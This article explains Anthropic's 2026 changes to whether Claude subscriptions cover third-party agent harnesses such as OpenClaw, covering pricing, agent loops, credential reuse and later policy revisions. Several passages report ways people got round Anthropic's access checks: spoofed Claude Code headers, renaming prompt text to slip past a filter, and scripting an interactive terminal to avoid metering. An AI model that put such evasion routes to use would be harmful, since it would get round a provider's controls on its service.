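# Anthropic's April 2026 decision to stop Claude subscriptions covering third-party tools such as OpenClaw

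## Claude plans, the API and how OpenClaw came to run on subscriptions

Claude is a family of large language models made by the American company Anthropic. People pay for it either through a fixed monthly subscription or by the amount of text they send to and receive from the model. In the winter of 2025–26, subscribers began using their monthly plans to run OpenClaw, a free agent program written by a programmer outside Anthropic. On 3 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the plans would stop covering this use, and people argued about costs, competition and what subscribers had bought. To follow that argument, readers need to know how the two kinds of payment differ, what a program like OpenClaw does with a model, and how a Claude subscription could cover use by a program that Anthropic did not make.

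### Two ways of paying

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Software connects to Claude through an API (application programming interface), and Anthropic charges for this use by the token, more for output than for input. The customer's program identifies itself with an API key, a secret string tied to a billing account. Morph's *Anthropic API Pricing* (2026), a guide from a vendor of tools for coding agents, lists the prices on 5 April 2026. Opus 4.6, the most expensive of the three current models, cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 and $15, and Haiku 4.5 cost $1 and $5. A later edition of Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists the newer Opus 5 at the same prices as Opus 4.6.

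At those rates, sending Opus 4.6 a conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, costs 50 cents. A reply of 1,000 tokens adds 2.5 cents. If the program then resends the conversation with one more question at the end, the customer pays for all of it again, though at a much lower rate where Anthropic has stored the processed text (prompt caching).

A Claude plan works differently. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan*, individuals in spring 2026 could take Pro at $20 a month or $200 a year, or Max at either $100 or $200 a month. The two Max tiers went by the names 5x and 20x, because they allowed five and twenty times as much use per session as Pro, as Anthropic's *About Claude's Max plan usage* explains. So the $200 tier cost ten times as much as Pro and allowed twenty times the use in a session. (The line-up has changed since: Anthropic now sells Pro, a single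 Max tier, a larger plan called Ultra, and Team and Enterprise plans for organisations, next to a free version.)

The monthly price buys use up to two caps, one for each five-hour session and one for each week. Anthropic's help pages list these caps as multiples of the Pro allowance, not as a number of tokens. Anthropic also warns Pro subscribers that the number of messages they can send depends on the length of the conversation, the size of any files and the choice of model. A subscriber therefore cannot tell from the plan how many tokens $20 buys.

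API customers pay roughly in proportion to their use, while subscribers on the same plan pay the same price whether they ask Claude three questions a week or reach the weekly cap every week. Subscribers who reach the cap cost Anthropic much more to serve, so the cost of providing a plan depends on how close its subscribers usually come to their limits. That depends a good deal on the program they use.

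### One request, followed through a harness

A language model on its own can only return text. To read a file or run a command, it needs a program, called a harness, that carries out the instructions in its output. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the term for the layer around the model that provides its tools and manages its context, which is all the text the model has to work from at a given moment.

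Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which one request from a programmer makes the model run four times. The programmer asks for the failing tests in a file called auth.ts to be fixed. The harness sends Claude that request, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. Claude replies with a tool call, which is a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and sends back the output, which lists three failures. Claude then requests the contents of two files, and the harness supplies them. Claude's third reply contains an edit to one file and a request to run the tests again. The harness makes the edit, runs the tests and sends back the output, which shows that all three pass. Claude then answers in plain text, with no tool call, and the loop ends.

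Each run takes in the standing instructions, the list of tools and everything that has happened so far, so the input gets longer as the task goes on. Suppose the opening material is 10,000 tokens and each turn of the loop adds 3,000. The four runs then take in 10,000, 13,000, 16,000 and 19,000 tokens, or 58,000 in total. If the opening material has *s* tokens and each turn adds *a*, then *n* runs take in *ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. For long tasks the second term dominates, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. With the same figures, a forty-turn task would take in 2.74 million tokens, about 47 times as many as the four-turn task.

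For very long sessions, real totals are lower than this formula gives, because harnesses replace old parts of the conversation with a summary when the context is nearly full. Prompt caching also cuts the cost of the repeated part. Still, a single typed sentence can set off a great deal of processing. How much depends largely on the design of the harness, which determines what goes into the context, how much of it stays there, and whether a new run starts without anyone asking for it.

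### Claude Code, the Agent SDK and claude -p

Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, is an agent meant mainly for programming. It runs in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands, and in other places such as a desktop app. Paid Claude plans cover it. Usually a person watches it work, interrupts when it goes wrong and types the next instruction.

Claude Code can also run unattended. The command `claude -p` takes a prompt from the command line and runs Claude Code non-interactively, so a script can start it. The Agent SDK (software development kit) offers the same machinery as a library for Python and TypeScript. Developers who call the API directly normally have to write the loop of tool calls and results themselves. With the Agent SDK, according to Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview*, the developer's application runs a copy of Claude Code and uses its loop, tools and context handling.

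A third-party program can pass a task to Claude Code through `claude -p` and wait for the answer. Anthropic's harness then manages the exchange with the model, but the third-party program determines which tasks to send and how often. This makes it harder to distinguish between Anthropic's tools and third-party ones.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had already built and left a software company, began OpenClaw in November 2025. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates its code repository to 24 November. In his post introducing OpenClaw, Steinberger says it began as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". It soon became Clawd, a name taken from Claude, and then Clawdbot, with a lobster as its mascot. Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name, a request he called polite and fair enough. The project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw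 three days later, because Steinberger found "Moltbot" awkward to say.

OpenClaw is a harness like Claude Code, but people use it as a personal assistant, giving it access to their email, calendar and files. It runs on a computer that the user controls, and the user directs it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack or another messaging app. It has no model of its own, so the user connects it to Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or some other model, and pays that model's provider. The program itself is free, and anyone may copy and change it.

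OpenClaw spread very fast. Users of GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, can mark a project with a star. Ecosyste.ms recorded 117,532 stars for OpenClaw on 30 January. By 15 February Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, put the figure at 196,000 and counted 600 contributors to the code. The project's GitHub page had about 359,000 stars in mid-April. A star takes one click, so these numbers measure attention. They don't show how many people kept OpenClaw running, or how many of those ran it on a Claude plan.

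On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, to work on agents, and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open and independent. He had spent the previous week in San Francisco talking to the major AI companies, and OpenAI was already sponsoring the project. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep supporting OpenClaw as an open-source project (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). So when Anthropic changed its rules seven weeks later, the creator of the best-known program affected was an OpenAI employee. OpenClaw could still run on Claude, and its users were paying Anthropic for that.

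### Work without anyone at the keyboard

In a chat, the model runs when a person sends a message. People take time to read the answers and do other things, so even a keen subscriber's account is idle for long stretches of the day.

OpenClaw can start without a message from the user. In the spring of 2026, a feature called the heartbeat ran the agent at regular intervals to check for anything needing attention, such as an urgent email or an unfinished task. OpenClaw's April documentation gives the default interval as 30 minutes, or one hour for users who had signed in with a Claude subscription. The heartbeat ran through the night unless the user set active hours. If the model found nothing to do, it returned a fixed code for "all well", and OpenClaw discarded the reply without showing it to the user.

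By default, each of these checks sent the model the history of the main conversation, which the documentation puts at about 100,000 tokens. An agent that checked every hour would send 2.4 million tokens a day before its owner had asked it for anything, or 4.8 million at the half-hourly interval. These figures are close to a worst case, because a new installation has little history to send and OpenClaw skipped the check if the user's checklist was present but empty. Users could also tell OpenClaw to begin each check with a fresh conversation, which reduced it to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, but many users never change default settings. The project has since replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*.

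Besides its idle heartbeat, OpenClaw went through the same loop of tool calls as any other harness whenever it found something to do or its owner sent it a task. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*, agents of this kind can use far more tokens than an ordinary chatbot and sometimes run 24 hours a day. Unattended work is not unique to third-party tools, since a script that calls `claude -p` every hour could do much the same with Anthropic's own harness. But OpenClaw made it the normal way of working for people who would never have written such a script.

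### How a plan came to pay for OpenClaw

A user who connected OpenClaw to Claude with an API key paid for every token it used. A cheaper method relied on the way Claude Code identifies its users.

According to Anthropic's sign-in guide, users can log in to Claude Code with the account that holds their Pro or Max plan, or with an API account. The subscription login uses OAuth, a common standard for letting a program act on someone's behalf. The user signs in on the provider's website, and the program receives a credential that it sends with later requests in place of a password. (Programmers also call this credential a token, but it is unrelated to tokens of text.) Anthropic uses the credential to identify the user's plan and counts the use against that plan's limits.

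Such a credential belongs to the account, and OAuth doesn't generally tie it to one program on the user's computer. Other harnesses could therefore store it and send it with their own requests, as long as Anthropic's servers accepted them. OpenClaw did this openly. An early version of *OAuth*, the page of OpenClaw's documentation on signing in, includes a procedure for people with Anthropic subscriptions. By April the page also covered the indirect route, in which OpenClaw reuses a copy of Claude Code that the user has already signed in to and passes work to it through claude -p. These methods could work whether or not Anthropic's terms allowed them.

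For a while, the project also recommended running OpenClaw on a Claude subscription. In the early 2026 version of its README, the first page visitors to the code see, Steinberger wrote that any model would work but that he "strongly" recommended Opus 4.5 on an Anthropic Pro or Max subscription, partly because the model handled long contexts well. Newcomers who followed this advice got an always-available agent running on Anthropic's most capable line of models, at a price they knew in advance.

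Plan limits still applied to OpenClaw. Once the agent had used up a Max subscriber's weekly allowance, the subscriber could not chat with Claude or use Claude Code until the limit reset. But an agent running on a timer could use a large share of the allowance on a day when its owner never opened Claude.

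## What Anthropic announced in April 2026 and the blocks that preceded it

In January 2026, three months before its announcement about OpenClaw, Anthropic began refusing requests that carried a subscriber's Claude credential but came from a program other than Claude Code. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a blog post by a programmer who uses Claude Code daily, puts the start at about 02:20 UTC on 9 January. People using OpenCode, Cline, RooCode or OpenClaw (then called Clawdbot) got an error saying their credential was "only authorized for use with Claude Code".

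### The January block

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, is the clearest example of what Anthropic was blocking. Web requests carry headers, short labels that identify the program that sent them, among other things. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that OpenCode spoofed these headers so that its requests appeared to come from Claude Code. This let OpenCode use a subscriber's credential to run Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, for a fixed monthly price.

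Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, confirmed on X that Friday that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". He said that the tools produced unusual traffic and sent none of the telemetry, the technical data used to trace faults, that Anthropic gets from Claude Code. Without it, Anthropic's staff could not see what had gone wrong when users had trouble, and could not help them. VentureBeat noted that users also tended to blame the model for errors in the harness. Developers on the programming forum Hacker News thought cost was a simpler explanation for the block, and in April Anthropic did give limited capacity as its reason.

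The new safeguards also led Anthropic's abuse filters to ban some subscribers automatically, which cut them off from Claude altogether rather than disabling a single program. Anthropic had intended to refuse the requests, but Shihipar acknowledged that the bans were a mistake, which the company was reversing.

OpenCode's developers responded at once by launching OpenCode Black, a $200-a-month tier that reportedly sent requests through a business API connection without needing the user's Claude login. OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, also announced that the project would work with OpenAI so that people who paid for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could use that subscription in OpenCode. Anyone who wanted to keep using Claude on an existing plan had to go back to Claude Code.

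In the same week, staff at Elon Musk's AI company xAI lost access to Claude through Cursor, a code editor. VentureBeat's sources described this as a separate matter. Anthropic was enforcing a clause in its commercial terms that forbids customers to use Claude to build competing products, and the block did not change what a Claude plan covered.

The January block was incomplete, and people were still running OpenClaw on Claude subscriptions in April.

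### The posts and the email

Late on Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced on X that from noon Pacific time the next day, Claude subscriptions would no longer cover use through third-party tools such as OpenClaw. He wrote that demand for Claude had grown and that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Anthropic would give priority to customers using its own products and its API.

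Anthropic also emailed its subscribers, and firloop's *Tell HN* post on Hacker News contains the full email to people on individual plans. Anthropic wrote in it that third-party harnesses put "an outsized strain on our systems". From noon on 4 April, subscribers could no longer use their plan limits for these tools. The policy covered all third-party harnesses, but Anthropic would enforce it first against OpenClaw and extend enforcement to the others "shortly". The email did not list the other tools or give dates for them.

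Another Hacker News thread, *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, reproduces the message sent to Team subscribers. That message gives the same start time, order of enforcement and explanation, but different compensation.

The change took effect on Saturday 4 April, though some outlets gave the wrong day. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* gives the start as 5 April, at noon Pacific time or 9 pm in central Europe. Both versions of the email give 4 April, as do the email quoted in InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026) and TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*. Time zones don't explain the difference, because noon on Saturday in California was still Saturday evening in Europe.

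Subscribers had less than a day between Cherny's announcement and the deadline, and the short notice itself drew complaints. According to InfoWorld, Steinberger wrote that he and the investor Dave Morin had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change but had only managed to delay it by a week.

### What stayed possible

Claude subscriptions still covered Anthropic's own products: Claude, Claude Code, and Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Nothing changed for people who ran OpenClaw with an API key. Subscribers could keep using OpenClaw with their Claude login if they turned on extra usage, a pay-as-you-go option that Anthropic bills on top of the subscription.

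After January, subscribers had two approved ways to use Claude, the API and Claude Code. The April rule allowed them to use the same Claude login in OpenClaw if they paid separately for what OpenClaw used. Anthropic had stopped including the tool in the price of the plan but did not forbid it, so calling the change a ban, as many people did, is inexact. For some users, though, the higher price had much the same effect as a ban. One subscriber who ran two copies of OpenClaw on the $200 plan said on X that metered billing would make this unaffordable, according to InfoWorld.

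The permission was also weaker than the email suggested. On the help page Cherny linked to, Anthropic wrote that plans supported "ordinary use of native Anthropic applications" and that it preferred people to connect third-party tools with an API key. It might "at its discretion" let subscribers use certain third-party tools if they had extra usage switched on. So Anthropic reserved the right to choose which tools could use the Claude login, and any tool it left out would need an API key.

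### The credit, the bundles and the refund

Anthropic offered subscribers on Pro, Max and Team plans a one-time credit towards extra usage. According to Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans*, it was worth $20 on Pro, $100 on Max 5x, and $200 on Max 20x or Team. For individuals, this equalled a month's subscription. To qualify, subscribers had to have joined by 9 am Pacific time on 3 April, before Cherny's post, so nobody could sign up just to collect the credit. They also had to turn on extra usage and claim the credit between 3 and 17 April. It expired 90 days after the claim. Enterprise customers and API account holders were not eligible.

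Anthropic described the credit in the email as a way to make the transition easier, and on the help page as a celebration of the launch of usage bundles, its new prepaid packages. Everyone on those plans received the credit, including people who had never used OpenClaw, and they could spend it on Claude Code or chat once they had reached their plan limits.

The bundles were a standing discount for people who paid in advance. Anthropic's *Buy usage bundles* lists three sizes:

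| Value of extra usage | Price | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $45 | 10% |
| $250 | $200 | 20% |
| $1,000 | $700 | 30% |

An individual could buy up to $2,000 worth of discounted usage a month, and a Team plan up to $3,000. Beyond that, Anthropic charged its standard rate for extra usage, which is the same as the ordinary API price, so subscribers who paid as they went saved nothing over using an API key. A subscriber willing to spend $700 at once on the largest bundle could still run OpenClaw more cheaply on a Claude login than on an API key. With that bundle, Opus 4.6 cost $3.50 instead of $5 per million input tokens, and $17.50 instead of $25 per million output tokens.

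Anthropic also told individual subscribers that a second email would arrive the next day with a way to get a refund if they preferred to leave. The message to Team subscribers, as posted on Hacker News, does not mention a refund.

### One subscriber's weekend

Take a programmer on the $200 Max plan who writes software with Claude Code and keeps OpenClaw running as an assistant on the same login. Until noon on Saturday there is one bill, for $200 a month, and both programs draw on the same session and weekly caps. After noon the charges divide as follows:

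| Use | Before noon on 4 April | After noon on 4 April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chat, Claude Code, Cowork | Included in the $200 | Included in the $200 |
| OpenClaw with the Claude login | Included in the $200 | Extra usage, on top of the $200 |
| OpenClaw with an API key | Separate API bill | Separate API bill |

If the programmer does nothing, OpenClaw can no longer use Claude through that login. To keep using it, they open the settings on the web version of Claude (the mobile apps lack the switch), turn on extra usage and claim the $200 credit, which Anthropic adds without charging their card. OpenClaw now spends from that balance starting with its first token, while Claude Code draws on it only after the plan limits run out. One benefit is that OpenClaw no longer uses any of the weekly allowance that the programmer needs for work.

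How long the credit lasts depends on the agent's workload. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst who had a Max plan and got Anthropic's email on the Saturday put the metered cost of OpenClaw at $25 to $50 a day for a demanding mix of coding, document review, sorting files and summarising large archives. At $25 a day the programmer's credit would last until the Sunday of the following week, and at $50 until Wednesday. Heise's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions* describes a January test in which Heise's video magazine, c't 3003, spent $109.55 in one day running OpenClaw on Opus through the API. At that rate the credit would be gone by Monday morning.

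After that the programmer pays $25 a day, or $750 over thirty days, which brings the monthly total from $200 to $950. With the largest bundle the same use costs $525, for a total of $725. At $50 a day the totals are $1,700 at the standard rate and $1,250 with the discount. Subscribers can set a monthly spending cap and switch on auto-reload, which buys more usage whenever the balance runs low.

The Forrester analyst found the metered price unacceptable and switched the assistant to the Kimi 2.5 model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. This cut the cost to about a twentieth. The analyst kept the Max plan for serious coding, so Anthropic still collected the same subscription fee but no longer had to serve that customer's OpenClaw traffic. Other subscribers wrote that they would cancel.

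### Where the Agent SDK fitted

Anthropic's email announced restrictions on "third-party harnesses", a term that was hard to apply to programs built with Anthropic's own Agent SDK. Cherny replied to questions on X that subscriptions still covered personal use of the SDK, such as running a private agent that the subscriber had written.

His answer seemed to contradict Anthropic's documentation. *Anthropic Bans OAuth Token Usage in Third-Party Tools*, a vendor's blog post, quotes February wording that barred subscribers from using their login in any other product, "including the Agent SDK". In the Hacker News thread on the Team email, one person linked to Cherny's reply and complained that many people wrongly believed Anthropic had banned third-party harnesses altogether. Another wanted Anthropic to allow NanoClaw, a small OpenClaw-like program that uses the SDK. A third asked about the code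 editors Zed and Emacs, which can show Claude in a side panel through the same SDK.

These programs were hard to classify because there are two ways to decide whose harness a program uses. The first is by the software that exchanges messages with the model. By that test, a program built on the Agent SDK uses Anthropic's harness, since the SDK runs a copy of Claude Code, and even OpenClaw would qualify whenever it passed a task to Claude Code through `claude -p`. The second is by the product that the person has installed and that decides when to send a task. By that test, OpenClaw is a third-party harness whichever route it uses, and so is NanoClaw. The email named OpenClaw without distinguishing between its routes, which favours the second test. Cherny's reply favours the first, but only for personal use, and it left open whether an agent that one person had written and thousands had downloaded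 still counted as personal.

Anthropic revised the policy more than once in the months that followed. On 15 June, it updated *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) to say that the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps still drew on subscribers' plan limits.

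## How the rule changed after April and where it stands

Within days of the April deadline, OpenClaw could again use Claude plans indirectly, through the user's own signed-in copy of Claude Code. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, quotes OpenClaw's documentation from around 21 April: "Anthropic staff told us OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again". (CLI, or command-line interface, here means Claude Code started from a terminal or a script.) OpenClaw's developers wrote that they now regarded this route as approved, including the use of `claude -p`.

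### April: permission by word of mouth

Anthropic made no formal announcement. A commenter on *Anthropic says OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again* (jmsflknr, 2026), a Hacker News post linking to the documentation, complained that there was "not even a tweet". The commenter traced the change in OpenClaw's code to about two weeks before the post, three days after Anthropic had said that OpenClaw would need extra usage.

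Peter Steinberger wrote in a Hacker News comment that he had spent time building for this kind of use because Cherny had said on X that it was allowed. He had even made OpenClaw switch off features that use a lot of tokens, such as the heartbeat, whenever it ran through Claude Code. But he said Anthropic was still blocking parts of OpenClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions that a harness sends before the conversation. He called the result a "weird limbo", in which the route should have worked but often didn't.

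According to another person in the thread, a harness that takes the login credential and calls the model directly may not use the plan, but an agent that runs its work in Claude Code may.

The April email had moved OpenClaw from plan limits to extra usage, both for direct logins and for work passed through Claude Code. After the permission, direct logins stayed on extra usage, but work passed through Claude Code counted against the plan again if Anthropic's filter did not block it.

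### The May credit

On 13 May, Anthropic announced that this would change again on 15 June. Subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for what the company called programmatic use. gihyo.jp (2026), a Japanese site for programmers, lists four things that would draw on it:

- the Agent SDK
- `claude -p`
- Claude Code GitHub Actions, which start Claude Code automatically from a code repository
- third-party apps that sign in to a Claude subscription through the SDK

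For individuals, the credit equalled the monthly price of the plan: $20 on Pro, $100 on Max 5x and $200 on Max 20x. Anthropic would deduct usage from the credit at API prices. According to VentureBeat (2026), unused credit would expire each month, and a subscriber who ran out could not use the plan's regular allowance instead. Programmatic use would then stop unless the subscriber had turned on extra usage.

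People disagreed about whether the change gave subscribers more or less, largely because they were comparing it with different things. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described Anthropic as bringing back support for outside agents on paid plans, with their usage metered separately. That was a fair description compared with the April email. But The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* pointed out that the SDK and `claude -p` had in practice been sharing the same limits as chat and Claude Code. People who used the SDK or `claude -p` heavily stood to lose most of the usage they had.

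The programmer in the earlier example, on the $200 plan, has an OpenClaw agent that uses $25 worth of tokens a day at API prices. In early May, running it through Claude Code cost nothing beyond the subscription, as long as usage stayed within the weekly cap. Under the new plan, the $200 credit would last eight days. The other 22 days of the month would cost $550 in extra usage, for a total bill of $750. In exchange, OpenClaw would no longer use up the allowance that the programmer needed for coding.

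The $20 Pro credit allowed much less use. Ben Hylak, co-founder of the software company Raindrop.ai, invited people to guess how many turns it would last. If each turn sends a 100,000-token conversation to Opus 4.6, the credit covers forty turns, before counting the cost of replies. Prompt caching could raise that to several hundred, because cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price to read, according to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog.

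Lydia Hallie, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, defended the plan on X by saying that the subscription price was the same and nobody would pay extra. The monthly fee was indeed unchanged. Theo Browne, a developer and YouTuber, told users of several third-party coding tools that their usage had been cut by a factor of 25, and accused Anthropic of disguising this as free credits. His figure can only apply to people who had been using much more than the credit would cover, and it implies that plan limits allowed usage worth many times the subscription price. Someone whose scripts used $10 worth of tokens a month would have lost nothing.

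### Interactive and programmatic use

The May plan classed use as interactive if a person chatted with Claude or worked with Claude Code in a terminal or code editor, and as programmatic if a script or another program started the work. Programmatic use can involve far more requests, which gave Anthropic a practical reason to treat the two differently. Axios estimated that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while an autonomous coding agent could generate thousands of requests.

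Browne's list of affected tools shows where the distinction between interactive and programmatic use failed. He named T3 Code, Conductor, Zed and Jean, which are mostly interfaces where a person types instructions to a coding agent and reviews its work. A programmer who uses Claude in Zed's side panel types a request, reads the answer and types another, much as a Claude Code user does. Because Zed reaches Claude through the SDK, Anthropic would have charged this use to the programmatic credit. But a programmer could give Claude Code a long task in the terminal and leave it unattended, and that still counted as interactive use. Critics concluded that the rule really separated Anthropic's interfaces from everyone else's.

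They were mostly right, though Anthropic did meter some of its own tools, namely `claude -p` and GitHub Actions. It left only its own tools on the plan, excluding third-party interfaces even when a person was watching them closely. The plans don't exclude all unattended work, since Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* currently lists handing off and scheduling tasks among the features of Pro. A rule based only on whether someone was at the keyboard would have left Zed on the plan and metered the scheduled tasks.

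Such a rule would also have been hard to apply, because Anthropic can more easily tell how a copy of Claude Code was started than whether the user is paying attention.

### The pause in June

According to 字母榜's Chinese report *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 June that the new credit from its May plan was in force from that day, then called the change off about two hours later. The company said that the credit was no longer available and that it was reworking how subscribers could use agents.

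So the bill was the same after 15 June as before it. Anthropic's help-page notice that day mentioned "third-party app usage", which probably meant only apps that signed in through the Agent SDK. The notice was on a page about the SDK, and the paused plan had covered no other third-party apps. Read on its own, though, the phrase seems to put every outside harness back on plan limits.

A complaint from three weeks later supports the narrower reading. In Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a programmer describes signing in to a Claude account directly from Pi, an open-source coding harness. Pi displayed a warning that third-party use "draws from extra usage and is billed per token", and the programmer reported that Anthropic did bill it that way. This is one angry customer's account, but the customer could see the charge, which fits the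 April rule.

### The October credits

On 7 October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its larger plans. For Max subscribers, the amounts were the same as in May. The May credit would have replaced plan limits for programmatic use, but the October credit went into a separate API account and left those limits unchanged.

Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* explains how the credit works. The subscriber links the plan to an organisation in the Claude Console, the website where customers manage API keys and billing. Each billing cycle, Anthropic adds the credit to that organisation's balance, uses it before any money the customer has paid in, and removes whatever is left at the end. New subscribers must wait seven days before claiming the credit. If it runs out and the organisation has no other funds, requests made with its API keys stop. Anthropic never charges API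 use to the Claude plan.

| Plan | May credit (withdrawn) | October credit |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | None |
| Max 5x | $100 | $100 |
| Max 20x | $200 | $200 |
| Team, Standard seat | $20 a seat | $20 a seat, pooled |
| Team, Premium seat | $100 a seat | $100 a seat, pooled |
| Enterprise | Varied by type of seat | None |

Anthropic caps the Team pool at $500 a month, which five Premium seats are enough to reach. A team with ten of them would have had $1,000 under the May plan. (At the end of October, Max 5x became Max and Max 20x became Ultra, with the same prices and weekly allowances, as EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported.)

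Before 7 October, a subscriber who ran OpenClaw with an API key paid for all of that usage. After that, the monthly credit covered the first part of it. If the programmer in the example used an API key, the $200 credit would again last eight days and the month would again cost $750 in total. But the programmer could still run OpenClaw through Claude Code and use the subscription instead, which the May plan would have ruled out.

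The credit works in third-party tools. 新智元's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026) reported that it could be spent in any tool that accepts a Claude API key, and described subscriptions and the API as now formally connected. Some outlets wrongly reported that all restrictions on third-party tools ended on 7 October. In its help-page update that day, Anthropic wrote "Nothing changes for your plan" and explained that the SDK and `claude -p` still drew on subscription limits when the user was signed in with a plan. API keys had already worked in third-party tools. Some subscribers now had free credit to spend there, but the credit did not help harnesses that used the subscription login.

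The command `claude -p` therefore uses the plan's limits when a subscriber is signed in with a plan, and the credit when they use an API key from the linked organisation. Anthropic's pages are slightly inconsistent on this point. *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* excludes Claude Code from the credits altogether, while the page on the credits excludes only interactive use. The update of 7 October lists `claude -p` with an API key as covered.

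On 17 November, Anthropic added another option, a beta called linked billing. It lets a developer build an app on Claude and have each customer pay for their own use, without asking for the customer's API key. The customer approves the link, sets a monthly spending limit and can cancel at any time. Digital Matters' *Claude Linked Billing* (2026) notes that this works only for organisations that pay Anthropic for API use. Someone with only a Claude plan cannot use it, and the monthly credits do not cover it.

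### Why the line is hard to enforce

In January, Anthropic was looking for programs that pretended to be Claude Code, but a harness that starts the real Claude Code doesn't need to pretend. Usually, Claude Code handles the login and OpenClaw neither reads nor forwards the credential, according to *Anthropic*, OpenClaw's current documentation page on connecting to Claude. OpenClaw keeps the same Claude Code process running between turns where it can. Anthropic's servers then receive requests from Anthropic's own program, with a paying subscriber's valid login.

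Anthropic can identify OpenClaw in this traffic only by looking at what the requests contain or how the account behaves. In April it filtered for parts of OpenClaw's system prompt. Steinberger said that users could get past the filter with "a few renames", after which Anthropic seemed to change its classifier. He declined to take part in working around it. Filtering for particular names misses anyone who changes them, while a looser filter risks blocking a subscriber who writes similar instructions for a private agent.

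An account's behaviour doesn't clearly show which tool it is using either. An account that sends requests all night might belong to an OpenClaw user, or to someone who has left Claude Code working on a large program. Anthropic could slow both down, but that would limit heavy use in general, which the session and weekly caps already do.

The May division would have been somewhat easier to enforce. Claude Code marks its session records as interactive or SDK, and OpenClaw uses these marks to find old sessions. Anthropic could have used the same distinction to meter usage without identifying the outside program. But a determined developer could have written software that types into an interactive terminal as a person would, which would have moved the work back under the subscription.

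Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* now bars developers from routing their users' requests through plan credentials, but lets subscribers sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code even when another company's platform hosts it. OpenClaw's developers used to cite permission from Anthropic's staff. They now refer users to Anthropic's help pages and warn that billing can change without an update to OpenClaw.

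### What each route draws on now

The bill depends on whether the harness contacts Claude directly or through Anthropic's software, and on whether the user signs in with a plan or an API key. OpenClaw's documentation tells users to check both, since using an API key with Claude Code still incurs API charges.

The direct subscription login is the least certain case. OpenClaw still offers it through a long-lived credential that Claude Code can generate. OpenClaw's requests carry a Claude Code version number because Anthropic checks this before allowing access to newer models. The documentation does not specify how Anthropic bills these requests, so the table's entry for this login is based on the April rule and the July report about Pi. *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that Anthropic now calls extra usage "usage credits". These are separate from the monthly API credits.

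| Route | What it draws on in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Harness uses the subscription login directly | Extra usage at API prices, as far as the evidence goes |
| Harness works through Claude Code, `claude -p` or the Agent SDK, signed in with a plan | Plan limits, then extra usage if the subscriber has turned it on |
| Harness uses an API key, directly or through `claude -p` or the Agent SDK | The API balance: monthly credits first on Max, Ultra and Team, then paid funds |
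| App uses linked billing | The customer's paid API account, without the monthly credits |

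## The case for the change and the case against it

When Boris Cherny announced the April rule, he justified it by citing a shortage of computing capacity. When critics accused Anthropic of turning against open source, he replied that he had contributed code to OpenClaw to make its prompt caching more efficient. In posts that InfoWorld quoted, he attributed the change to "engineering constraints". He wrote that Anthropic's systems were "highly optimized for one kind of workload" and that the company kept optimising them so that it could offer its best models to as many people as possible.

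### Why a fixed price needs idle subscribers

His colleague Thariq Shihipar had described part of that optimisation six weeks earlier, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The Claude Code team builds its whole harness around prompt caching, which lets requests reuse text that Anthropic has already processed. The team tracks how often this happens and treats a low rate as an incident that engineers must deal with. Caching makes requests cheaper, which lets Anthropic set more generous plan limits. Anthropic could therefore afford those limits partly because it had designed the program that used them, while an outside harness got the same limits without having to meet the same caching standard.

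Fuli Luo, who leads the team behind Xiaomi's MiMo models, described OpenClaw as wasteful in *Anthropic Cuts Third-Party Harness Subscriptions* (Luo, 2026). Luo wrote that it answered a single query with several rounds of low-value tool calls, each a separate request carrying more than 100,000 tokens. Luo expected the higher bills to do some good, because developers who pay for every token have a reason to waste fewer of them. Luo also warned other AI companies against selling tokens at a loss. Luo had a commercial interest in the matter, since MiMo competes with those companies and had launched its own token plan at almost the same time.

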